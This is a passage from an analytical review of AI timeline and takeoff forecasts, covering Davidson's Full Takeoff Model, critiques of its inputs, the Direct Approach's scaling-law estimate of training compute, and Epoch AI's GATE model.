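| Share of tasks automated | Lowest gain in output | Highest gain in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In Davidson's model, most of the speedup comes in the late stages of automation. Going from 75% to 90% of tasks automated adds far more than automating the first 20%, because every remaining task is a bottleneck and fewer of them remain.

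The Full Takeoff Model has three functions of this type, according to its mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. One produces ordinary goods and services, another hardware research, and the third software research. The inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and total factor productivity, a catch-all for how efficiently the economy uses the other inputs.

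Capital matters because some tasks need machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI with no extra capital would increase GDP about sixfold and hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. He had only weakly relevant evidence for how tight these limits are. *GATE* (2025), a later model written for economists as well as AI researchers, also links compute to the range of tasks that AI can perform.

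### One turn of the loop

Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10^32 effective FLOP, so AI can readily perform 20% of the tasks in the economy. AI research is probably easier to automate than the average job. Davidson guessed in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that AI might by then have automated 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. If it had automated only 20%, the factor would be about 1.3. Both numbers are close to the lowest gains the formula allows, 1.67 and 1.25, so they do not depend on vast numbers of AI workers.

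If the factor of 1.8 applies to both kinds of research, software improves by 56% a year instead of 31%, which cuts its doubling time from 2.2 years to 1.2. The doubling time for FLOP per dollar falls from three years to 1.7.

The economy also grows faster. Spending on the largest training run is a share of GDP in the model, so if GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending grows 4 percentage points faster.

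Excluding the one-off gain from using a larger share of existing chips, these three sources of growth added up to 76% a year before automation and now add up to 124%. The next tenfold increase in effective compute therefore takes a little under two years instead of three. The larger run then trains AI that can perform more tasks, which speeds up research by more than 1.8 times, and the cycle repeats.

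Two things work against the loop. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the benefit of automating any given set of tasks fades with time. The tasks that AI cannot yet do also slow everything down. In Davidson's central scenario the newly automated tasks more than make up for both. He gave the median doubling time of each quantity, in years, at several points before full automation:

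| Time before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, progress in chips and algorithms speeds up only slightly until a few years before full automation. Doubling times for both are less than a fifth shorter five years before full automation than ten years before it. Growth in world output speeds up earlier, but Davidson thought the output figures were too high because the model assumes that companies put new AI to work without delay.

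### From eight years to three

Davidson reached his estimate of takeoff in stages.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple model, human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 years |

The eight years are 4 OOMs divided by 0.5 OOM a year. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks that lengthen takeoff to about twelve years for the same gap. For example, a better chip design may need a new factory, and new chips add only gradually to the existing stock. Letting AI do some of the work then cuts takeoff to about five years. This is the largest change in the sequence. As the previous section of the calculation shows, it happens because progress doesn't accelerate much at the start of takeoff but covers the last part of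 the gap very quickly.

The final estimate comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. Davidson linked inputs he expected to go together, such as a high training requirement and a wide gap. When a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, he redrew every input except the training requirement.

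This ruled out many combinations of a low training requirement and a wide gap. If AGI needs only a few OOMs more than existing systems, a wide gap would mean the 20% system had already been built. The median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs and takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the chance that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened takeoff by another year.

Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for things the model leaves out. All the figures below are in years and are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

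| Percentile | Monte Carlo | Davidson's own view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

In the text of his summary, Davidson gives the 90th percentile of the simulations as about 11 years. His adjustments barely changed the median but made both extremes more likely. The model assumes that AI improves smoothly as compute and research increase, but Davidson put about a 6% chance on a substantial jump near human level, which could carry AI across even a wide gap in months. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, because companies need time to bring AI into their research, move staff to other work and collect training data.

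He called these probabilities "massively in flux". They also depend on which tasks he counts. Counting from when AI automates 20% of tasks in hardware and software research, rather than in the whole economy, gives a median of 4.3 years in the simulations and 5 in his own view. This count starts earlier because AI probably reaches 20% of research tasks while it can still do less than 20% of tasks elsewhere.

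Takeoff in this sense is about what AI could do, and actual use would probably lag behind. Davidson expected that, if AGI is safe to use, it would take about ten years to go from AI doing 20% of economic tasks in practice to doing more than 95%. But he thought AI would go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year, because by then there would be a huge supply of AIs to do research.

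### Why the date of AGI moved to 2043

The median date of full automation in the simulations is 2043. Davidson put the Bio Anchors median at 2053 and stressed that both used the same distribution of training requirements, although he made two adjustments. He raised the requirement by one order of magnitude, since AGI is a harder target than TAI, and he cut from 10% to 4% the probability that even evolution's total compute would be too little.

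Their effects on the date can be estimated from the Bio Anchors trend lines. Around 2050 those lines rise by about 0.26 OOM a year, so one extra OOM delays the date by almost four years. Bio Anchors gave a 47% probability of TAI by 2050. Spreading the freed 6 percentage points over the other anchors in proportion to their weights raises this to 50%, which would make the median about two years earlier. Together the adjustments make AGI slightly later, so they cannot explain why Davidson's date is earlier.

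Davidson's model reaches AGI earlier than Bio Anchors because effective compute grows faster. Davidson estimated that AI developed before AGI brings the date forward by about six years by speeding up research and enlarging the economy. Faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two more. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion. In Davidson's model, it keeps doubling every three years until it reaches about 1% of world GDP, and AGI usually arrives before that in his simulations.

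Some other features of his model delay AGI, so the net difference is smaller than eight years when the comparison uses single best guesses for the inputs:

| Compute to train AGI, 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates are for TAI, which is easier to achieve than automating all cognitive work, so the table understates how much sooner Davidson's model reaches the same target. The difference is greatest in the last row, where a wide gap means AI can help with research for many years before it can do all cognitive work.

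These dates leave out another way to reach full automation early, which is to train a smaller model and let it think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Computing power for this would be plentiful. If a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, its chips perform 10^29 effective FLOP per second. Davidson assumed that one AGI needs 10^16 effective FLOP per second to work at human speed, so the same chips could run 10 trillion of them. A tiny fraction of those could replace the tens of thousands of people who work on advanced AI software. Developers could instead stop at a smaller training run and use the spare computing power to let the AI think for longer. Davidson thought this could lower the compute needed to train the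 system by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

This is why people quote both 2043 and roughly 2040 for the same model. The best-guess run, with one central value for each input, reaches full automation in 2044 without the option of longer thinking and around 2040 with it. The Monte Carlo median of 2043 comes from thousands of runs with different inputs, including many in which AGI takes far more compute than the central value. A tenth of the runs reach full automation before 2030, but a fifth do so only after 2070 or not at all this century. (The model's online description gives yet another median, 2045, with a takeoff of 3.6 years.)

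### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In the Full Takeoff Model, an early AGI usually leaves less time for a gradual transition, because a low training requirement limits the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI. If AGI needs only 4 OOMs more effective compute than today's largest run, and no existing system can do 20% of cognitive tasks, that gap must be smaller than 4 OOMs.

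Takeoff is also faster if AGI is easy to train, because the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI can do 20% of tasks. A company could then buy most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and train a model with 100 times as much compute. If the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks were 2 OOMs, that purchase alone could close it, without new chip designs or algorithms. Using more of the world's chips for training earlier would leave less room for such a jump, though it might also alert investors sooner and make AGI arrive earlier.

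Davidson reran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower than before. This moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least 10^38 FLOP.

The relation reverses if the training requirement stays fixed and only the gap changes. A wider gap then means the 20% system needs less compute and arrives earlier. That system has more time to speed up research, so AGI comes sooner even though takeoff lasts longer. With a narrow gap, AI gives little help until just before AGI, which arrives later and more suddenly.

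Davidson became more confident of AGI by 2060 because a very high training requirement is not enough to delay it that long if weaker systems can already add trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably speed up chip design. He thought a delay past 2060 would probably require both a high training requirement and a narrow gap between weaker systems and AGI.

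## Which assumptions drive Davidson's results, and do they hold?

Davidson moved each input from a conservative value (slower takeoff) to an aggressive one (faster takeoff) while keeping the others fixed, then ranked the inputs by how much they affected takeoff. The table lists his top seven, with an example of the effect each can have. The third example comes from Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique that Davidson encouraged him to publish.

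| Rank | Input | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training requirement for AGI | Median cut from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | Takeoff shortens from 2.9 to 1.7 years, AGI moves from 2043 to 2034 |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Cut from 4 to 3.3 OOMs | Takeoff shortens from about 5 years to 4 |
| 3 | Penalty for parallel research (λ) | Lowered from 0.7 to 0.1 | AGI moves from 2040 to 2045 |
| 4 | Returns to software research (r) | Raised from 1.25 to 2.5 | AGI about 3 years earlier, faster takeoff |
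| 5 | Ease of automating AI research | Allowed to exceed that of other work | Takeoff shortens from about 4 years to 3 |
| 6 | Bottlenecks from unautomated tasks (ρ) | Tightened from −0.5 to −1.25 | Automating half of research multiplies output by at most 3.5 instead of 8 |
| 7 | Longer thinking in place of training | Allowed | AGI about 5 years earlier |

These changes differ in size and come from separate runs, so they don't reproduce the ranking. The ranking also applies only to takeoff. Longer thinking ranks last, but it moves the date of AGI more than doubling the returns to software does.

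Changing many inputs at once has far larger effects than changing one. In the central scenario of the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff lasts 5 years with best-guess inputs, 0.4 years with aggressive ones and 27 years with conservative ones.

Testing inputs one at a time can also mislead, as an outside reviewer of a draft pointed out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays AGI by five years with Davidson's best guesses, but a commenter on Kannegieter's review found a delay of only two years with the aggressive settings. The outside reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs.

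### How good is the evidence for the effective FLOP gap?

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson based his estimate of the gap on eight considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training requirement for AGI | Sets a maximum | 5 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |
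| Limits of existing AI | Sets a minimum for the 20% system's compute | 3 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

*Existing AI.* AI revenue had been doubling about every two years, while the compute used in the largest training run grew tenfold in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could already do 1% of cognitive tasks, and each doubling of that share also takes ten times the compute, then reaching 20% takes a little over four orders of magnitude more compute, or more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP. This assumes that two trends that happened to coincide will continue to do so, and Davidson did not know how the market researchers had arrived at their revenue figures.

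Differences between kinds of task are the most relevant evidence, because the gap reflects how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Davidson started from Finnveden's extrapolation of language benchmarks, which gave 4 to 5 OOMs. He lowered this to 3 because newer training methods improve faster with scale, then raised it to 5 because real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. The 2 OOMs he added are a guess. The extrapolation left out the benchmark on which models did worst.

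The reviewer also compared AlphaStar with GPT-1, an early language model. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 4 OOMs more compute to train. If some jobs need systems trained like AlphaStar, the gap could be much wider. He noted that this difference might add to the one between language tasks, for a total of more than 8 OOMs.

The board game Go is an example of progress within one kind of task. About 2,800 Elo rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute gained DeepMind's program 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap took 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Starting from just below professional level, it took 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

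The reviewer thought games were the wrong sort of evidence altogether. AI had already passed the best humans at some games when it could barely begin other work, so the gap between weak and strong Go players shows little about the gap between easy and hard jobs. Davidson agreed that single games understate the gap between jobs, but kept them as evidence.

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, and evolution also improved the brain's "software" about threefold, the gap is 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. A human brain is about 100 times the size of a rat's, and starting from rats gives a gap of 4 to 6 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether rats bred for office work could do a fifth of that work, though Davidson thought the idea was "not crazy".

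The estimate of 2 OOMs from human IQ is just as fragile. It assumes that larger models need more data, but people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. Dropping the extra data halves the gap to 1 OOM. Measuring between IQs of 70 and 125 instead of 45 and 155 halves it again, so the same brain scans can give a gap of either 2 or 0.5 OOMs.

*Partial automation.* Davidson imagined an economy with 100 basic tasks, where every job uses 90 of them and employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then enter almost all jobs at about the same time, shortly before it could do them completely. This thought experiment shows how the gap could be narrow, but Davidson gives it twice the weight of the argument from horizon length.

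The reviewer objected mainly to how Davidson combined this evidence. Several of the figures are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 1 OOM and another shows that it is at least 4, then the gap is at least 4, not somewhere in between. Applying that rule to Davidson's own figures gives a gap of at least 4 or 5 OOMs, whereas his central estimate is 4.

This objection is persuasive, and it changes a number without touching the model's form.

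### One curve for every task

The model requires estimates of how much compute it takes to automate 1% of tasks, 6%, 50% and so on. Davidson derives all of these values from the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Each extra order of magnitude of compute makes more tasks automatable than the last, and going from about 1% to 20% always takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%.

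Davidson did not believe that second rule, and his best guess was that the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one. But if AGI took only 10^30 FLOP and the gap were 4 OOMs, equal stretches would mean that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could do 1% of tasks. Developers had already trained models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and AI was earning far less than the $500 billion a year that 1% of the world's cognitive work is worth. He shortened the lower stretch so that his forecasting model could handle such cases.

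Oddly, under this rule, raising the training requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for all tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but still expects 20% of tasks to take 10^32. The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks grows from 4 OOMs to 7, so the gap between 1% and 20%, which the rule sets at half that size, grows from 2 OOMs to 3.5. The compute for 1% of tasks therefore falls by a factor of about 30, from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and investors in the model "wake up" about two and a half years sooner.

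Linking the two stretches is somewhat reasonable, because tasks that are spread out above 20% may be spread out below it too. But the forecaster in this example has learned nothing about easy tasks, and she can't enter her view without changing the code. Davidson expected a different curve to change his results "somewhat" and the size of the gap to matter more.

A similar problem affects his conclusion that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. This result comes from widening the gap while holding every other input fixed, but whatever widens the gap might also affect other inputs. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing work, the tasks left to people may also hold research back more. Widening the gap to 7 OOMs, lowering ρ to −1.25 and ruling out longer thinking makes takeoff slower and AGI later.

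Davidson's model also uses a fixed list of tasks, with weights from 2020. Davidson argued that the growing importance of unautomated tasks in the model can stand in for new kinds of work. However, if new kinds of work that AI can't do keep appearing, the compute needed to automate everything depends on the date, and the model would need a different form because it treats that amount as a constant.

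### Objections to other inputs

Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates, three of which change numbers in the model. The first is that λ should be lower. Doubling the number of researchers produces 62% more effective research if λ is 0.7, but only 7% more if it is 0.1. He thought AI research would be unusually wasteful because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work and hype attracts investors who know little about the field.

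A commenter replied that secrecy and ignorant investors are common in other industries too, and Kannegieter conceded part of this. The commenter also argued that the penalty shouldn't apply to an AI assistant that makes every researcher twice as fast, because this differs from having twice as many researchers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* does allow for this once AI reaches AGI, giving AGIs a 60-fold advantage over human researchers, including a factor of ten for thinking faster.

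The same report has a stronger reply, which is that past data only determine the product of λ and r. If λ is lower, r has to be higher for the model to match past progress, and the forecast then barely changes, apart from a longer wait before extra spending produces results. Kannegieter lowered λ without changing anything else, so his five-year estimate probably overstates the delay.

He also thought that automation would multiply GDP by perhaps 1.5 where Davidson's model doubles it, which would leave less money for research. In his exchange with Davidson, he accepted that investment can still grow if AI gets a larger share of GDP. Faster GDP growth has only a small effect early in takeoff anyway. In the earlier example of one turn of the loop, it supplied only 4 of the 48 percentage points that automation added to the growth of effective compute.

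His third argument was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would delay AI by about 20 months. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035 at 40%, so the expected delay was about eight months.

A commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* worried about the compute used by failed attempts. If developers had to train a million full-size candidates before one worked, they would need six orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson's definition of the training requirement gives experts two to five years to experiment, but doesn't allow for anything near a million full-size runs. Developers would probably not search that way, though, because, as the commenter observed, they can often predict a new design's full-size performance from runs several orders of magnitude smaller.

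The reviewer also discussed the fifth input in the ranking, whether AI research is easier to automate than other work. AI research requires deep understanding and creativity, which makes it harder to automate. But much of it is coding, where computers can check answers automatically and so generate unlimited training data, and AI companies are better placed than anyone to reorganise their own work. These last two points support Davidson's assumption that AI research is easier to automate, but they don't show how much easier.

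### What the model leaves out

The Full Takeoff Model does not include data or training environments. Its training requirement covers the compute to process the examples, but the model does not account for whether those examples exist. Davidson acknowledged this and suggested a broader model in which developers could cross the gap with more compute or better data. He noted that, unlike compute, the supply of high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years.

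Kannegieter also argued that data could get worse. AI-written text is filling the internet, and Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on such text can lose the rarer parts of the original data. Buying human work may not help, since Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site used language models for their tasks. Courts might also ban models trained on copyrighted books.

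These are reasons to expect data to cost more, but they don't show that its quality will fall. Developers can keep the text they collected before AI writing spread, and they can filter what they add. Kannegieter accepted that synthetic data could solve the problem if it stayed faithful to the real world and was as varied as real data. Data could still run short even if its quality holds up. Adding a shortage to the model would change the model's form, and whether it lengthened takeoff would depend on how quickly developers could make more data.

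In the model, AIs are also used as soon as they are trained, and the people whose tasks they take over move to other work at once. Davidson expected real delays to make AGI later and takeoff slower, but he thought they would be short in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to win over. His definition of "readily" accounts for part of the delay by narrowing the gap between training and use, and he lengthened his takeoff estimate by hand to allow for the rest.

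The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap can substitute for a delay between inventing something and using it. Both shorten takeoff, but they produce different paths. Near AGI, software progress in the model can speed itself up, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. This acceleration can continue only if the delay also shrinks towards zero, which can't happen if companies always need at least a few months. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that delays will vanish or to include them in the model.

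Another of the reviewer's objections would make the forecast date for AGI earlier. Davidson multiplies the amount of compute by the efficiency of the software, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency is equivalent to doubling compute at any scale. A study by Droppo and Elibol (2021) suggests that better algorithms help more in larger runs. They compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Above a certain size, the compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer grew as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute.

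Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would then make the transformer's advantage (10^12)^0.18, or about 150, times larger. Three such advances before AGI would together give a factor of several million that the model leaves out. This number is unreliable because it extends one comparison across 12 orders of magnitude. It is more plausible that the advantage grows with scale, and Davidson himself mentioned that some algorithmic advances help large runs more than small ones.

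The reviewer also doubted that a macroeconomic model suits the subject, and compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. In the model, software improves smoothly as research accumulates. The reviewer thought that a trick like chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a qualitative change that efficiency measurements can't capture, and that another such trick might bring full automation within a few years. Davidson partly allowed for this by manually adding about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

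Some of these doubts can be tested. The reviewer proposed starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade, weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, and listing surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The first test would be weak because Davidson chose some inputs to fit those same years.

### Would more compute be enough?

Finally, Kannegieter rejected an assumption behind everything so far, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. He argued that language models lacked abstraction and common sense, that more compute would not supply them, and that companies therefore couldn't trust AI with safety-critical work until someone made a new breakthrough. He expected progress to pause at such points for an unknown time, and AI to make workers more productive without replacing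 them until a breakthrough came.

His evidence came from tests of the models available by 2023, so it tells us little about the far more capable ones built since. But the logical point doesn't depend on those tests. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, raising the training requirement in Davidson's model is a poor way to represent that, because enough money and research always meet the requirement eventually.

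Rejecting the premise doesn't necessarily imply a later date. One commenter agreed with Kannegieter that scaling up existing language models would not produce AGI, but expected those models to become good enough research assistants to help people find a better design. That design might need much less data and compute, so AGI could arrive suddenly, well before any training run reached the size that Davidson's model requires.

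## Can the compute needed for AGI be estimated without the brain?

Davidson took his most influential input, the training requirement, almost unchanged from Bio Anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu objected in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) that estimates based on biology are hard to test. Bio Anchors has many adjustable inputs, and its answers span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

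The Direct Approach works from measurements of language models instead of the brain. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model to write long texts that an expert can't tell from human work.

### What the Chinchilla scaling laws changed

The method uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the one that Barnett and Besiroglu used, known as the Chinchilla law after a language model with 70 billion parameters:

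L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data (a token is about three-quarters of a word). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

A larger model reduces the second term, and more data reduces the third. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. Cotra had relied on older scaling laws, in which data grew as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. The Chinchilla results implied that data should grow about as fast as the number of parameters.

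For a forecaster who fixes the size of the model, the Chinchilla results raise the estimate of training compute. Cotra's formula gave her brain-sized model about two training examples per parameter, while the Chinchilla results suggest something like 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, or 10 to 15 times as much data and compute. On the simplified trend lines, the medium-horizon model would become affordable four or five years later.

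If a forecaster fixes the level of performance, the same discovery makes the predicted date earlier. Developers can still divide their compute in the old way, so finding a better division can only reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. A reader of Cotra's 2022 post asked how a more efficient way to train models could be a reason for later dates. It can be one only if the forecaster infers the size of the model from the size of the brain.

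Another reader doubted that it does. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more each second, and both have drawbacks, so evolution may have built larger brains than would be optimal under the Chinchilla law. A much smaller model might then match a person by training on far more data. A third reader replied that such a model might know as much as a person but would learn new things more slowly. If Cotra was right in 2022 that the first transformative models would not need to learn quickly, fixing the level of performance makes more sense.

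### From prediction errors to a convincing scientific paper

The Direct Approach sets a fixed level of performance, but nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model can do research. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore converted loss into the amount of text a judge, reading one token at a time, would need to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model's predictions, the more text the judge needs. They called this amount the model's k-performance.

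In the method's chess example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the model is probably about as good as a grandmaster. The method assumes that an AI is at least as competent as an expert if its work is indistinguishable from the expert's, which is also the idea behind Alan Turing's imitation game.

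The judge starts with even odds and updates them after each token. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model would each be to write every token. For this judge, the average evidence per token equals the part of the loss above E. The judge stops on reaching a chosen level of confidence, γ. A human judge notices less, so the formula multiplies the length of text by a slowdown factor, s:

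k = s × (2γ − 1) × ln[γ/(1 − γ)] / (A/N^α + B/D^β)

At 90% confidence, the terms containing γ come to 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. Epoch AI published an interactive version of the method with A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch AI chose scientific research as the task because AI that could do research cheaply would probably transform the economy. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, and Epoch AI's staff were 80% confident that k was between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers. Their median estimate of the slowdown was 53.

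The calculation then runs backwards from the text to the compute:

1. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs 21,000/53, or about 400.
2. The loss must therefore be within 1.76/400, or 0.0044, of its minimum.
3. The cheapest way to get there is a model with 1.8 × 10^15 parameters trained on 4.7 × 10^18 tokens.
4. The training compute is 6 × 1.8 × 10^15 × 4.7 × 10^18, or about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

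This estimate happens to be close to the Bio Anchors median of about 10^35, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. With these constants, k grows only as the 0.15th power of compute, so making the convincing text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. The staff's range for k alone spreads the estimate over 13 orders of magnitude, and the slowdown factor adds almost 10 more between its 15th and 85th percentiles.

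The slowdown also means that if judges turn out to be ten times less perceptive, the training requirement falls by 6.5 orders of magnitude, even though the research is no easier. This makes sense for a test of imitation, but it is a weakness in a measure of scientific ability.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Copying people almost perfectly would be enough to do their work, but it isn't necessary. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Developers may also find ways to get good reasoning with less compute than it takes to train a giant model to imitate it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated their result as an upper bound. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and recommends making this much more obvious to readers.

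The bound is soft because the assumptions could fail in the other direction. The scaling law has to hold for many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested. It also comes from ordinary internet text, and scientific writing may follow a different law. The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, but the last chapter of a book can depend on a detail in the first.

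Step 3 also has a practical problem. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, less than a millionth of what the example requires. So the calculation gives a theoretical amount of compute for learning by imitation, and nobody could carry out the training it describes.

Barnett and Besiroglu saw testable inputs as their method's main advantage over Bio Anchors. They proposed two tests but had run neither when they published. The first would measure the slowdown by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated guesses about who wrote it. The second would apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go and compare the results with the compute that had been enough to master each game.

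In July 2023 Epoch AI changed its interactive model to account for the difference between an upper bound and a best guess. On a logarithmic scale, it moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. This lowers the example from 10^34.7 to 10^31.9 FLOP. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but gave no measurement to support the size of the adjustment.

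With this adjustment and its own trends for spending, chips and algorithms, Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2029 for TAI, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI stressed that these dates came from extending trends and did not represent the authors' overall views.

### Barnett's own estimate

In 2023, Barnett centred his personal estimate of the compute needed for TAI on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. He reached this by lowering the Direct Approach's result by a few orders of magnitude, so it isn't independent evidence for the adjusted figure above.

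One critic thought even this estimate was too high. He suggested that TAI might need only 4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, which took about 10^25 FLOP. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was the same size. Barnett replied that better algorithms should count too. He thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly about 3 orders of magnitude in effective compute, which would put his 10^32 FLOP only 2.3 more steps of that size beyond GPT-4.

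Barnett's dates were much later than this suggests. He expected TAI within about 15 years if nothing delayed it, but his overall median was 20 to 30 years away, and he gave only a 2% chance of TAI before 2030. A reader who knew the Full Takeoff Model pointed out that its aggressive settings, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, gave a 28% chance of full automation by then. A difference of one order of magnitude in required compute could hardly explain the gap.

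Barnett agreed that the requirement wasn't the main reason. He said Davidson's model ignores regulation, coordinated delays, war and the chance that the model is wrong. He also thought robots were too unimpressive in 2023 to become extremely capable within a few years. When he put 10^33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms into the model, it projected that world output would start growing by more than 30% a year in about 2032. He added roughly four years to that date for robots.

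The reader accepted this as an explanation for the later median but not for the 2%. If there is at least a 20% chance of no serious delay, the 28% should fall to no less than 5.6%, and doubts about the model should raise a probability as low as 2%. AI companies might also use AI to improve algorithms, or to help design chips, before anyone had good robots. Barnett conceded that he should probably have said 3% to 6%.

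He later raised the published figure to 5% and then to 18%, but said that most of the change came from the awkward sliders in the tool he used to draw the curve. He had also become more optimistic about how quickly chip production could grow. The published probability therefore rose ninefold although his view had changed only modestly.

### GATE and the decision to invest

Epoch AI's later model, *GATE*, again bases its training requirement on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups it with the Full Takeoff Model for this reason. The default requirement for automating all tasks is 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. *GATE* calls the default a rough estimate from Cotra.

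GATE also borrows Davidson's effective FLOP gap but measures it as a fraction of the remaining distance. The largest training run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 11 orders of magnitude below the requirement. By default, AI starts automating new tasks a little before the halfway point, at about 10^30.5 FLOP. From there, the share of tasks it can do rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

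share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5)/6

The 0.1 is the share of tasks that GATE treats as already automated, and C is effective compute. Each additional order of magnitude of effective compute adds 15 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks at 10^33.5 FLOP and all of them at 10^36.5 FLOP.

As in Davidson's model, letting an AI think for longer can replace some of its training. Using 100 times as much compute to run the AI has the same effect as using 10 times as much to train it. By default, running compute can increase by at most a factor of 100,000, which replaces 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A training run of 10^34 FLOP could therefore be enough for full automation, although the hardest tasks would take a very large amount of compute to run.

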